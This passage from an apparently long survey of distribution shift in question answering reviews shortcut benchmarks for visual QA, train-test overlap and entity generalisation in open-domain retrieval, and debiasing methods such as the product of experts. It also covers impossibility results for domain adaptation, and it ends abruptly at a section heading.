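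Suppose a group has 100 questions about roses, of which 70 have the answer "red", 20 "white", 6 "yellow" and 4 "blue". The normalised entropy is 0.63, so the group qualifies. The average count is 25 and the cut-off is 30, so every answer except "red" is rare. An answer that is common in one group can be rare in another, as "red" would be in a group of questions about violets.

A question-only network scored 34.8% on common answers and 24.0% on rare ones. UpDown, which detects the objects in an image and then weighs their relevance, scored 49.1% and 42.1%. LXMERT, a larger model pretrained on millions of pairs of images and text, scored 57.7% and 49.8%. The gaps between common and rare answers are much smaller than the drops on VQA-CP, but they widen for rarer answers. LXMERT gave a common answer in place of a correct rare one 25% of the time with the usual cut-off and 42% with a much stricter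 one.

Kervadec and colleagues also trained a model that was given a correct list of the objects in the image instead of having to recognise them. Its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was, which suggests that models rely on priors largely when they recognise objects poorly. Rare answers may also be harder to recognise, so some of the gap for ordinary models could reflect that difficulty rather than a learned preference for common answers.

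### Shortcuts that use the image

A model can use the image and still take a shortcut. If the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket, "tennis" is usually right. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched the VQA v2 training set for such rules. They reduced each example to the words in the question, the objects a detector found in the image, and the answer, ignoring word order and the positions of the objects. They then used a program to find combinations of words and objects that often occurred with the same answer.

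They kept rules that were right at least 30% of the time in training. Roughly 90% of the about 1.12 million rules combined words in the question with objects in the image. The racket rule was right for 98% of the 667 training questions and 99% of the 291 validation questions it matched. It fails on "What sport field is in the background?" when the image contains a racket but the field is for soccer.

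Their benchmark, VQA-CE, uses the 63,298 validation questions for which every matching rule gives a wrong answer. UpDown scored 33.9% on these counterexamples and 76.7% on questions that at least one rule could solve. ViLBERT, another pretrained model, scored 39.2% and 80.5%. These gaps probably overstate the models' reliance on shortcuts, because the counterexamples include fewer yes/no questions and may be harder for other reasons.

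Stronger evidence comes from cases where a model and a rule make the same mistakes. One rule predicts "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the image contains a skateboard. It applied to 31 validation questions and was right on 27. UpDown and ViLBERT answered "skateboarding" to all 31, including the four where that was wrong, while a question-only model never did. Dancette and colleagues chose this rule because it agreed closely with the models, so this example does not show how common such behaviour is.

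Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, built VQA-VS to compare nine kinds of shortcut. Four use only the question, two use only the image and three use both. For each example, they chose the question word most strongly associated with the answer, using

association = log [f(w, a) · K / (f(w) · f(a))],

where f(w, a) is the number of examples with both word w and answer a, f(w) and f(a) are their separate counts, and K is the total number of examples. They chose objects in a similar way. They then grouped the test questions by these features and picked out the rare answers in each group, as in GQA-OOD. The training set was a random 70% of the VQA v2 questions.

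| Test questions | UpDown | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 65.2% | 72.2% |
| Answer rare for the question type | 32.4% | 36.5% |
| Answer rare for the keyword | 45.1% | 52.0% |
| Answer rare for the object | 33.4% | 37.7% |
| Answer rare for the question type and object | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Answer rare for the keyword and object | 54.3% | 62.5% |
| Average of all nine sets | 46.8% | 53.7% |

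Both models did worse on each of the nine sets than on the ordinary test set. However, 79% of the questions in the question-type set are also in the object set, so the low scores on these two sets are not independent evidence of two shortcuts.

Si and colleagues also varied the share of common-answer examples in UpDown's training data while keeping the total number of examples fixed. As the share rose, accuracy on rare answers fell substantially. Accuracy on common answers rose little once those examples made up 30% of the data. Training mostly on rare answers therefore lowered accuracy on common ones only slightly.

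### Testing on another dataset

The benchmarks above each rearrange or select questions from a single source. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) trained models on one dataset and tested them on others. They used VQA v2, GQA, Visual Genome, which has no yes/no questions, and VizWiz, whose photographs and spoken questions come from visually impaired people. The table gives the accuracy of ALBEF, a model pretrained on 14 million images that writes its answers instead of choosing from a list.

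| Training dataset | Tested on VQA v2 | Tested on GQA | Tested on Visual Genome | Tested on VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 72.1% | 50.1% | 39.2% | 19.8% |
| GQA | 50.3% | 64.2% | 22.8% | 12.5% |
| Visual Genome | 33.4% | 23.6% | 44.6% | 12.3% |
| VizWiz | 34.4% | 22.8% | 9.1% | 47.1% |

On every test set, models did best when trained on the same dataset. The smallest gap was on the Visual Genome test, where training on Visual Genome beat training on VQA v2 by over 5 points. VizWiz was the hardest dataset to transfer to, but its photographs are often blurred and 28% of its questions are unanswerable.

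The gap may arise because the datasets have different answers. To test this, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues compared models only on questions whose answers were frequent in both training sets. On GQA, the gap between models trained on GQA and models trained on VQA v2 was still 14.1 points, the same as before.

They also inspected ViLBERT's errors by hand. After training on VQA v2, it often answered "2" to Visual Genome questions whose answer was "1". After training on Visual Genome, it sometimes answered that a bareheaded skateboarder was wearing a helmet. Question wording also mattered. When the answer is "dog", GQA questions usually begin "What animal", while Visual Genome has questions such as "Who is holding the Frisbee?" ViLBERT trained on GQA was 47 points less accurate on the Visual Genome "dog" questions than on the GQA ones.

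Scoring accounts for some of the accuracy lost on unfamiliar datasets. An answer of "table" gets no credit if the reference answer is "on table", and such format mismatches are more likely when the dataset is unfamiliar. When people judged ViLBERT's answers, its accuracy rose by up to 33.5 points. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets narrowed but did not close.

### Ignoring an input or combining both crudely

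In extractive reading comprehension, a model needs the passage to do well because it has to select its answer from there. In visual question answering, many answers are "yes", "no", a colour or a small number, so a model can get 43.0% on VQA v2 without seeing the image. The problem persists in some recent vision-language models, which could identify items in a diagram about as well without seeing it (Chi, Hou and colleagues, 2025, *CHIMERA*).

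Like the date rule for "St. Kazimierz Church" in SQuAD, the racket rule combines both inputs crudely, so hiding the image does not reveal it. Detecting it requires an image with a racket and a question about a different sport. For the same reason, training a model against a question-only adversary can discourage it from ignoring the image but does not directly target rules that combine words and objects. Counterfactual images and questions could break such rules if they change the answer but keep the cues.

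## Open-domain question answering under distribution shift

Most open-domain question answering systems use a retriever model to select passages from a large collection and a reader model to produce an answer from them. The collection is often English Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of about 100 words each.

BM25, a standard sparse retriever, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. It needs no training questions, but it misses synonyms. Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), a widely used dense retriever, has one BERT encoder, E, that turns a question q into a vector (a list of numbers) and another, F, that does the same for a passage p. It scores a passage by the inner product

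score(q, p) = E(q) · F(p).

Training raises this score for passages that answer the question and lowers it for others. The system computes all the passage vectors in advance.

Distribution shift can affect either the retriever or the reader. If a question has an unfamiliar form or names an unfamiliar entity, the question encoder E may place it near the wrong passages. The passage encoder F may likewise misplace passages from a new document collection. The reader may then have to work from less relevant text than it saw in training. If a question is about recent events, the collection may lack the answer, or the reader may have stored an outdated one.

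### Test questions that repeat training questions

Even a test set with no shift can overstate how well a system handles new questions. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, compared the training and test sets of three datasets. They matched answers automatically and had annotators look for paraphrases of 1,000 test questions per dataset.

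| Dataset | Test answers also in training set | Test questions with a paraphrase in training set |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 63.6% | 32.5% |
| TriviaQA | 71.7% | 33.6% |
| WebQuestions | 57.9% | 27.5% |

For example, the NQ-Open test set contains the question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", and the training set contains "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Of 100 such pairs examined, 81 differed by only a word or two.

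They then compared exact match on repeated and new questions in NQ-Open. FiD and RAG retrieve passages and generate an answer from them, while T5-11B and BART are closed-book models. The nearest-neighbour system returns the answer to the most similar training question.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | Repeated answer only | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
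| RAG | 44.5% | 70.7% | 34.9% | 24.8% |
| T5-11B | 36.6% | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| BART | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.7% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

BART did no better overall than looking up old answers. Part of the gap may arise because the questions in the last column are harder, since they are less likely to have common answers such as countries and small numbers. Still, when a system scores lower on a new dataset than on NQ-Open, some of the drop may come from losing the repeated questions.

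### New combinations and new entities

Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, asked what makes the new questions hard. They split each question q into a set of parts S(q), consisting of its question word, verb, named entities and other phrases. "Who is the main character in Green Eggs and Ham?" yields "who", "is", "main character" and "Green Eggs and Ham". They then defined three groups of test questions:

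- Overlap: some training question contains every part in S(q).
- Compositional: the training set contains every part in S(q), but no single training question contains them all.
- Novel entity: S(q) includes a named entity that appears in no training question.

Annotators checked the automatic grouping. The table gives exact match on NQ-Open.

| System | Overlap | Compositional | Novel entity |
|---|---|---|---|
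| FiD | 78.9% | 40.0% | 47.7% |
| RAG | 75.8% | 30.4% | 37.7% |
| T5-11B | 81.5% | 17.5% | 12.6% |
| BART | 76.3% | 5.9% | 3.4% |

The closed-book models did worst on questions about new entities, which they had stored little information about. On compositional questions, 63.2% of T5-11B's answers also appeared in the training data. The systems with retrieval did worst on new combinations of familiar parts.

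Retrieval accounts for some of the loss. The top 20 passages contained the correct answer for 89.5% of overlap questions, but for only 74.7% of compositional and 75.4% of novel-entity questions. To test whether unfamiliar names impaired the reader model, FiD, Liu and colleagues replaced the new name in 100 novel-entity questions and their passages with one from the training set. FiD gave the same answer in 73% of cases, and some of the changed answers came from errors in the replacement procedure. FiD could therefore usually handle an unfamiliar name when the passages supplied its context.

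On compositional questions, accuracy was lower for entities that appeared often in training. For example, when asked "How many farmers are there in the USA?", the model answered 2.2 million, although the retrieved passages included both "3.2 million farmers" and "2.2 million farms". As with SQuAD's matching shortcuts, it chose a number of the right type from text that resembled the question. But questions about common entities are also often ambiguous. Half of the development questions that name "US" have more than one reasonable answer.

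### Simple questions about rare entities

Unfamiliar entities are a bigger problem for retrievers. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) built EntityQuestions from facts in Wikidata, a public database. They wrote question templates for 24 relations, such as place of birth, and filled each with up to 1,000 facts to produce questions like "Where was Arve Furset born?" The table shows how often the top 20 retrieved passages contained the answer.

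| Test questions | DPR trained on Natural Questions | DPR trained on four datasets | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1% | 79.4% | 64.4% |
| EntityQuestions, average | 49.7% | 56.7% | 72.0% |
| "What is the capital of X?" | 77.3% | 78.9% | 90.6% |
| "Who is X married to?" | 35.6% | 48.1% | 89.7% |
| "Where was X born?" | 25.4% | 41.8% | 75.3% |

The design probably favours BM25, because each question contains a name that a relevant passage is likely to repeat, though the same is true of many real questions. DPR did well on the entities with the most Wikipedia links and much worse on rarer ones, while BM25 was less sensitive to an entity's popularity.

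Sciavolino and colleagues then fine-tuned DPR on one relation at a time, using training and test facts that had no words in common. Accuracy on birthplace questions rose from 25.4% to 73.9%. It rose just as much when the training questions used a different wording, "What is the birthplace of X?" DPR could therefore generalise to unseen entities once it had trained on that kind of question.

Most of the improvement came from the passage encoder. Updating it alone gave 72.8%, compared with 45.4% for updating only the question encoder. Before fine-tuning, the vectors of passages that answer birthplace questions lay close together, so a better question vector could do little to separate them. *Zero-shot Slot Filling with DPR and RAG* (2021) points to a similar weakness in filling in missing facts about entities. It notes that a RAG system whose passage encoder had trained only on Natural Questions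 retrieved worse than BM25.

Another approach is to choose documents by the entities named in the question instead of by similarity scores. In *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions*, Shavarani and Sarkar (2024) got more accurate answers this way than with the dense and sparse retrievers they tested.

### Training retrievers on more datasets

Training DPR on four datasets instead of one raised its average on EntityQuestions by 7 points and lowered its score on Natural Questions by less than 1 point. This is an out-of-distribution gain, but DPR still trailed BM25 by 15 points. The extra datasets added both new entities and new kinds of question, so the result does not show which of these helped.

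Adding a single type of entity question helped less. After fine-tuning on birthplace questions alone, DPR's average on EntityQuestions rose from 49.7% to 56.2%, but its score on Natural Questions fell from 80.1% to 62.8%. When it was fine-tuned on birthplace questions and Natural Questions together, its Natural Questions score fell only to 70.8%, but its EntityQuestions average dropped to 47.4%. Accuracy on birthplace questions still improved by 27 points, so accuracy on the other 23 relations must have fallen by an average of about 3.6 points. The same calculation gives average losses on the other relations of 0.7 points when the added questions were about headquarters and 6.6 points when they were about creators.

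Training one retriever on several tasks can also lower its scores on those tasks. *KILT* (2020), a collection of tasks that require looking things up in Wikipedia, includes a DPR model trained jointly on eight datasets. *Improving Multitask Retrieval by Promoting Task Specialization* (2023) reports that separate retrievers for each task beat this model on five of the eight, and that stronger separate retrievers beat it on all eight. *Large Language Models as Foundations for Next-Gen Dense Retrieval* (2024) also found that joint training lowered scores on every task, though by less in larger models. These comparisons test retrievers on the tasks they were trained on, so they don't measure accuracy on new datasets.

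### Sixty-five million generated questions

Lewis, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *PAQ*, tried to anticipate test questions by generating 65 million "probably asked questions" from Wikipedia:

1. One model ranks all 21 million passages by how likely people are to ask about them, which it has learned from Natural Questions. The top 10 million go forward.
2. Other models pick out likely answers in each passage.
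3. A question generator writes questions for each answer.
4. A full open-domain system then tries each question without seeing the source passage. A pair survives only if the system's answer matches the original one.

The final check removed about three quarters of the questions, including many that were wrong or ambiguous. In one version of the data, it cut 58.0 million questions to 14.1 million question-answer pairs, yet accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.6% to 44.3%.

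Lewis, Wu and colleagues trained BART on PAQ and also used PAQ to build RePAQ, which finds the best-matching stored question and returns its answer. The columns below show overlap with the original Natural Questions training set.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | Repeated answer only | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, Natural Questions only | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
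| BART, with PAQ added | 28.2% | 52.8% | 24.4% | 9.4% |
| The same, then Natural Questions again | 32.7% | 69.8% | 22.2% | 7.5% |
| RePAQ | 47.3% | 73.5% | 39.7% | 26.0% |

The last column shows large gains, but PAQ may contain the questions tested there. In 89% of RePAQ's correct answers, the stored question was a paraphrase of the test question. RePAQ's gains therefore came mainly from wider coverage. RePAQ scored 36.9% on Liu and colleagues' novel-entity questions, about 11 points below FiD, which reads passages.

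PAQ also improved a dense retriever. When Sciavolino and colleagues trained DPR on PAQ instead of Natural Questions, its average on EntityQuestions rose from 45.1% to 59.3%. They then kept its passage vectors fixed and trained a separate question encoder for each relation, which raised the average to 68.4%, close to BM25. The retriever was still searching passages, so it had learned more than a list of answers. However, PAQ may cover many of the same entities, so this does not show that the benefit extends to entities missing from it. *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions* (2023) describes a successor that also extends coverage, using all 21 million passages because many of its target questions involve less popular entities.

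### Memory against the retrieved text

A reader model that has memorised an answer may repeat it even when the retrieved passage contradicts it. To measure this, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, changed the answers in passages. For example, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, but the model still answered "Germany".

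In their main test, the replacement was a random answer of the same type (person, date, number, organisation or place) from the same dataset. They gave the altered passage directly to a T5 reader, bypassing the retriever, and counted only questions that the reader had answered correctly with the original passage. The memorisation ratio is

M = p(original) / [p(original) + p(substitute)],

where p(original) and p(substitute) are the shares of questions on which the reader gives each answer. Suppose it gives the original answer to 20 of 100 questions, the substitute to 50 and something else to 30. Then M is 20/70, or about 29%. The ratio ignores the 30 other answers, some of which may also come from memory.

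Memorisation increased with model size. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, M rose from under 15% for the smallest T5 model (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion). M also rose when the passages used in training were less relevant, presumably because relying on them was less useful. An extractive reader, which has to copy its answer from the passage, almost never gave the original answer, but it switched to some third answer at least 15% of the time.

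To remedy this, Longpre and colleagues added substituted passages to the reader's training data, making it about a quarter larger. Exact match in this table is for the unaltered questions and passages.

| Test set | M before | M after | Exact match before | Exact match after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, training questions | 29.5% | 2.6% | 70.9% | 64.9% |
| Natural Questions, answer seen in training | 27.1% | 1.9% | 62.7% | 64.2% |
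| Natural Questions, answer not seen in training | 1.5% | 0.0% | 32.9% | 40.0% |
| NewsQA | 9.3% | 0.6% | 21.4% | 25.8% |

Here a remedy both reduced reliance on memorised answers and raised out-of-distribution accuracy, as the NewsQA row shows, but it is less certain that the two are linked. Accuracy rose most where M was already only 1.5%, so there were few memorised answers of this kind to remove. Every substituted passage contains its answer, whereas many retrieved training passages do not, so the reader model may simply have learned to rely more on the passage.

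Following the passage is not always right, either. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a date or number in the passage with a name, the original reader still gave its memorised answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions, and so avoided a nonsensical one.

Real conflicts are often between sources, and a reader model trained to rely on a single passage has not learned to choose between two that disagree. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) introduced a dataset of real search results in which annotators labelled the type of conflict, such as complementary information or conflicting opinions. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) notes that even Wikipedia passages can support incompatible answers.

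Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ReFilter*, found that retrieving more passages kept raising the chance of finding the evidence, but accuracy peaked and then fell as irrelevant text accumulated. They trained a small filter to weight each token of the retrieved text before it reached the language model. After training on general data, the filter had the best average score on five biomedical datasets it had not trained on, but it beat the strongest alternative by at most 1.8 points. It also did well on four general datasets, but one of them, HotpotQA, is part of KILT, which its training data drew on.

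### Newer retrievers on new datasets

*BEIR* (2021) introduced a broad benchmark that tests retrievers on datasets they were not trained on. According to the survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), several dense retrievers that beat BM25 on in-domain data did poorly on BEIR, and training on large sets of generated questions helped only somewhat.

Retrievers built on large language models now lead such benchmarks. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) compares open models on 30 datasets, using a statistical model to separate a retriever's quality from the difficulty of each dataset. Retrievers that receive a task description with the query generalised best on average. Those specialised for complex reasoning often did worse across the wider range of datasets. LLM-based retrievers handled misspellings better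 than BERT-style ones, but replacing words with synonyms remained a problem for all types.

Fine-tuning can still undo some of this generality. In *RVR*, Qian, Chen and Choi (2026) fine-tuned three retrievers on QAMPARI, a dataset of questions with many correct answers. They tested the retrievers on QUEST, which has queries such as films about bats that are not superhero films, and on WebQuestionsSP. The table gives the share of correct answers found in the top 100 passages before and after fine-tuning.

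| Retriever | QAMPARI | QUEST | WebQuestionsSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 54.2% → 63.2% | 23.8% → 18.7% | 77.4% → 65.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 52.9% → 63.5% | 21.4% → 18.4% | 76.1% → 61.5% |
| INF-Retriever | 62.3% → 66.0% | 26.6% → 26.3% | 77.4% → 67.1% |

All three tests searched the same copy of Wikipedia, so the losses came from a change in the questions and not in the documents.

The training objective also mattered. Qian and colleagues trained another version on QAMPARI to find the missing answers, given the question and the relevant passages already found. They used it for a second search after the original retriever. Compared with running the original retriever twice, this raised the share of answers found on QUEST by 1.2 to 3.3 points but lowered it slightly on WebQuestionsSP.

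A method that improves accuracy on one group of datasets can likewise reduce it on another. In *The Wisdom of Many Queries* (2026), a new way of weighting generated training queries raised the average score by 1.0 point on BEIR and 1.3 points on questions that require several documents, but lowered it by 1.6 points on two other test sets.

### Questions dated after training

A retrieval system can acquire new facts without retraining if someone updates its collection. In RePAQ, for instance, this means adding or deleting question-answer pairs. However, Zhang and Choi's results on changed answers show that a current copy of Wikipedia is not enough if the reader model still favours old answers.

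Without new documents, a model should decline to answer questions about events after its training. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, tested this in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using news questions from 2023 and from August to December 2025. The 2025 questions came after every model's training cut-off. Ordinary instruction-tuned models answered 6.3% of the 2023 questions and 5.2% of the 2025 questions exactly right, and declined to answer 24.5% of the 2025 questions. Versions trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step declined only 16.7% of the 2025 questions, and versions trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model declined 8.2%. The reasoning versions therefore guessed more often about events they could not have learned about. The accuracy figures are weak evidence about the effect of time, since the models got almost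 none of the 2023 questions right either.

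## Three views of what the remedies can achieve

Researchers disagree about how much these remedies can do. On the debiasing view, artefacts are identifiable faults in the training data, and the right training method can stop a model from learning them. On the breadth view, out-of-distribution accuracy depends mainly on how varied a model's pretraining text and training questions are, so remedies aimed at particular artefacts add little. On the measurement view, the usual tests cannot show whether reliance on artefacts has fallen. The measurement view is about evidence, so it is compatible with either of the others.

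### Training the artefacts away

Many artefacts are simple enough for a small model to exploit, and the debiasing view turns this into an advantage. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, use such a model to keep a larger one from learning the same shortcut:

1. Train a "bias-only" model that can use nothing but the artefact. For VQA-CP, it sees only the question type. For SQuAD, it scores each sentence by the words it shares with the question.
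2. Freeze the bias-only model and train the main model alongside it. For each training question, multiply the two models' probabilities for every answer, rescale them to sum to 1, and compute the error from this combined prediction. Only the main model's parameters change.
3. Discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone on test questions.

If p is the main model's probability for each answer and b is the bias-only model's, the simplest version, the bias product, is

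combined probability = softmax(log p + log b).

In an invented example, the only possible answers to "What color is the door?" are "white" and "green". The bias-only model gives "white" 0.8 and "green" 0.2, and the main model gives each 0.5, so the combined prediction is 0.8 and 0.2. Training raises the main model's score for the correct answer in proportion to how far the combined probability falls short of 1. The shortfall is 0.2 if the door is white and 0.8 if it is green, whereas it would be 0.5 in either case if the main model were training alone. The main model therefore learns less from questions that can be answered using the artefact and more from counterexamples.

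The multiplication has a justification in probability theory. Split the input into the part that carries the artefact and everything else. If the two parts are independent once the answer is known, then

p(answer | input) ∝ p(answer | everything else) × p(answer | artefact) / p(answer).

The bias-only model supplies the artefact's contribution, which encourages the main model to supply the rest. (Clark and colleagues leave out the division by p(answer).)

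The independence assumption is often too strong, as Clark and colleagues showed on a task with three possible labels. They added one marker that usually indicated the correct label and a second that signalled when the first was random. The bias-only model received only the first marker. When that marker was random, the main model learned to counteract the bias-only model and gave the indicated label a probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would give it about 33%.

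Their solution, the "learned-mixin", is the weighted combination that Ko and colleagues later used to correct for answer position. It multiplies log b by a weight that the main model sets for each question:

g(x) = log(1 + exp(w · h)).

Here h is the main model's internal representation of the input and w is a list of weights it learns. Since g(x) cannot be negative, the main model cannot simply reverse the bias. When g(x) is near 0, the bias-only model has little effect, and a value of 1 gives the bias product. In the marker experiment, g(x) was about 0 when the first marker was random and averaged 1.91 otherwise.

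The main model can also set g(x) close to 0 on every question and learn the artefact itself. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues added a penalty to the training error:

penalty = λ · H(softmax(g(x) · log b)),

where λ sets its strength and H is entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. On SQuAD, the penalty raised the average g(x) from 0.13 to 5.16.

The table gives accuracy for VQA-CP, F1 for SQuAD and exact match for TriviaQA. The adversarial version of SQuAD uses Jia and Liang's AddSent sentences. For the "places" test, Clark and colleagues removed questions about places from the TriviaQA training data and tested models on such questions.

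| Test set | No debiasing | Bias product | Learned-mixin | Learned-mixin with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2 | 39.2 | 39.9 | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| SQuAD, attacked | 42.5 | 47.2 | 42.3 | 51.8 |
| SQuAD, ordinary | 80.6 | 78.6 | 80.4 | 75.9 |
| TriviaQA, places | 41.2 | 44.4 | 41.2 | 47.8 |
| TriviaQA, ordinary | 59.3 | 60.0 | 61.6 | 57.7 |

Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the penalty's strength using the out-of-distribution test sets, which may explain why the last column looks best. Without the penalty, the learned-mixin gained 9.5 points on VQA-CP and nothing on the other two out-of-distribution tests. The SQuAD gains also depended on knowing how the attack worked. The bias-only model ignored numbers and pronouns in the question because the added sentences never repeat them. When that model used all words, the bias product's gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.9.

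Even so, the method needs no training examples from the new distribution, and researchers can apply it to existing datasets as they discover more artefacts. It is still in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) applies it to judging whether one sentence follows from another. However, as with answer position, someone has to identify the artefact first. The method also weakens the training signal from every question that the bias-only model gets right, including questions that could have helped the main model learn real comprehension.

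### Breadth of data and pretraining

Supporters of the breadth view can point out that the largest improvements came from models that nobody had designed to resist a particular artefact. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared pretrained models such as BERT with older networks on seven language datasets, and found that the pretrained models lost substantially less accuracy under distribution shift. More diverse pretraining data could help further, but larger models were not necessarily more robust.

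The MRQA competition allows a more direct comparison for question answering. All teams had the same six training datasets, so their systems differed mainly in the pretrained model and the training method. The table shows average F1 for the systems whose teams described them and for the organisers' stronger baseline.

| System | Pretrained model | Six training datasets | 12 other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
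| D-Net | XLNet and ERNIE 2.0 | 84.1 | 72.5 |
| Delphi | XLNet | 82.3 | 70.8 |
| HLTC | XLNet | 81.0 | 69.0 |
| CLER | BERT-Large | 80.2 | 66.1 |
| Adv. Train | BERT-Large | 76.8 | 62.2 |
| Organisers' baseline | BERT-Large | 76.3 | 61.8 |
| HierAtt | BERT-Base | 71.1 | 56.1 |

The systems rank in the same order on both sets of data, and those built on XLNet, a newer pretrained model than BERT, lead both. The remedies contributed much less, according to Fisch and colleagues. Training on an additional language task raised the CLER team's score by 0.7 points on development data but did not improve D-Net's best model. Adv. Train used a second network trained to identify which dataset each question came from, and trained the main model to prevent this. It gained 1.9 points over the smaller BERT baseline but only 0.4 over the larger one. The Delphi team, in *An Exploration of Data Augmentation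 and Sampling Techniques for Domain-Agnostic Question Answering* (2019), tried paraphrasing questions and passages by machine-translating them into another language and back, but left this out of their final system because it had not helped.

Fisch and colleagues also tested whether a little data from the target datasets could make up for a weaker model. They fine-tuned BERT-Large separately on a small sample from each of six of them. The model's average F1 rose by 4.6 points, but it caught up with D-Net on only one of the six.

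This is stronger evidence for pretraining than for adding question answering datasets, since every team trained on the same ones. More data was not always better, as the Delphi team improved its results by using fewer examples from SearchQA and TriviaQA. Awadalla and colleagues later found a similar link between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores across more than 350 models.

A model could improve on all 18 datasets without relying less on artefacts. The improvement could come from understanding passages better, or from getting better at exploiting patterns that many of the datasets share.

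### What the usual tests can show

The measurement view begins with this ambiguity. Suppose, as an invented example, that a shortcut model answers 95% of questions correctly where an artefact holds and 30% where it fails. A careful model gets 85% right in both cases. If the artefact holds in a share s of the questions, the shortcut model scores

95s + 30(1 − s) = 30 + 65s.

| Test set | Share where the artefact holds | Shortcut model | Careful model |
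|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 90% | 88.5% | 85% |
| Another dataset with much the same artefact | 85% | 85.25% | 85% |
| A dataset that weakens the artefact | 50% | 62.5% | 85% |

The shortcut model is more accurate than the careful one whenever the artefact holds in more than about 84.6% of questions. If a debiasing method turned the shortcut model into the careful one, its prediction bias would fall from 65 points (95 − 30) to 0, but its accuracy on the second dataset would also fall, by 0.25 points. A researcher who looked only at that accuracy score would conclude that the method had failed.

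A model's score on a second dataset can also rise even if it relies on the shortcut as much as before. If better pretraining raised the shortcut model's two accuracies to 98% and 33%, its score on the second dataset would rise by 3 points, but its prediction bias would still be 65 points. Mikula and colleagues argue that real question answering datasets share artefacts, as does *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025).

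A benchmark that breaks the artefact avoids this problem but creates another if researchers know how the benchmark works. For example, a model that has learned to avoid the usual answer might be right on 30% of questions where the artefact holds and 95% where it fails. On a test set where the artefact holds in only 10% of questions, this model scores 88.5% and beats the careful model, even though it still relies on the artefact to decide which answer to avoid. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney et al., 2020) reports this problem with VQA-CP, where many methods exploit the known reversal of the answers between the training and test sets.

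On the measurement view, a claim of reduced reliance needs a direct measure such as prediction bias, although the remedies may still work. Such a measure covers only the shortcuts that researchers have already identified, so it cannot rule out reliance on others.

### A limit on any method

No training method can guarantee good results on a new distribution without assumptions about how it differs from the old one. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved a precise version of this for tasks with two possible labels. Their learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from the test distribution. They considered three assumptions:

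- Covariate shift: only the distribution of inputs changes.
- Similar inputs: the two input distributions are close, by a measure suited to the kind of rule the learner can use.
- A shared rule: some single rule of that kind has low error on both distributions.

Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a shared rule are enough together. For any rule of the permitted kind, the difference between its errors on the two distributions is at most

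d + λ,

where d is the distance between the input distributions and λ is the lowest total error that one rule can achieve across both. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift cannot replace either assumption. With covariate shift and only one of the others, every learner has some task on which its error is at least 50% with a probability of at least one half, however many examples it receives.

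The proof uses two tasks that the learner cannot distinguish because it gets the same data in both. In the case without a shared rule, the inputs are points at tiny, equal intervals along a line. Training inputs come only from the odd-numbered points, and all have the label 0. Test inputs come only from the even-numbered points, and their labels are all 0 in one task and all 1 in the other. The training and test inputs are very similar, and covariate shift holds in both tasks because no test point appears in the training data. Any prediction that is right in one task is wrong in the other, so the learner's two error rates add up to 100%, and at least one is 50% or more.

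Reweighting gives more importance to training examples that resemble the test inputs. In one constructed task, it reduced the error from 100% to almost 0, but in another with the same training data, it raised the error from almost 0 to 100%.

The theorem describes the worst case, and Ben-David and colleagues note that adapting to new distributions clearly works in practice. The theorem matters here because training data that fit both a shortcut and the intended rule cannot determine which one a model learns, as in the stars and moons example. Each view therefore relies on something besides fit to the training data. Debiasing methods require a researcher to know which cues are spurious. The breadth view assumes that varied data make new questions more familiar and make models more likely to learn rules that work across datasets. Measuring reliance on shortcuts also requires knowing which shortcut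 to test.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) observe that few language-processing papers state their assumptions. Most implicitly assume that each question has one right answer and that covariate shift holds. Ben-David and colleagues showed that covariate shift alone does not guarantee generalisation.

### What each view predicts

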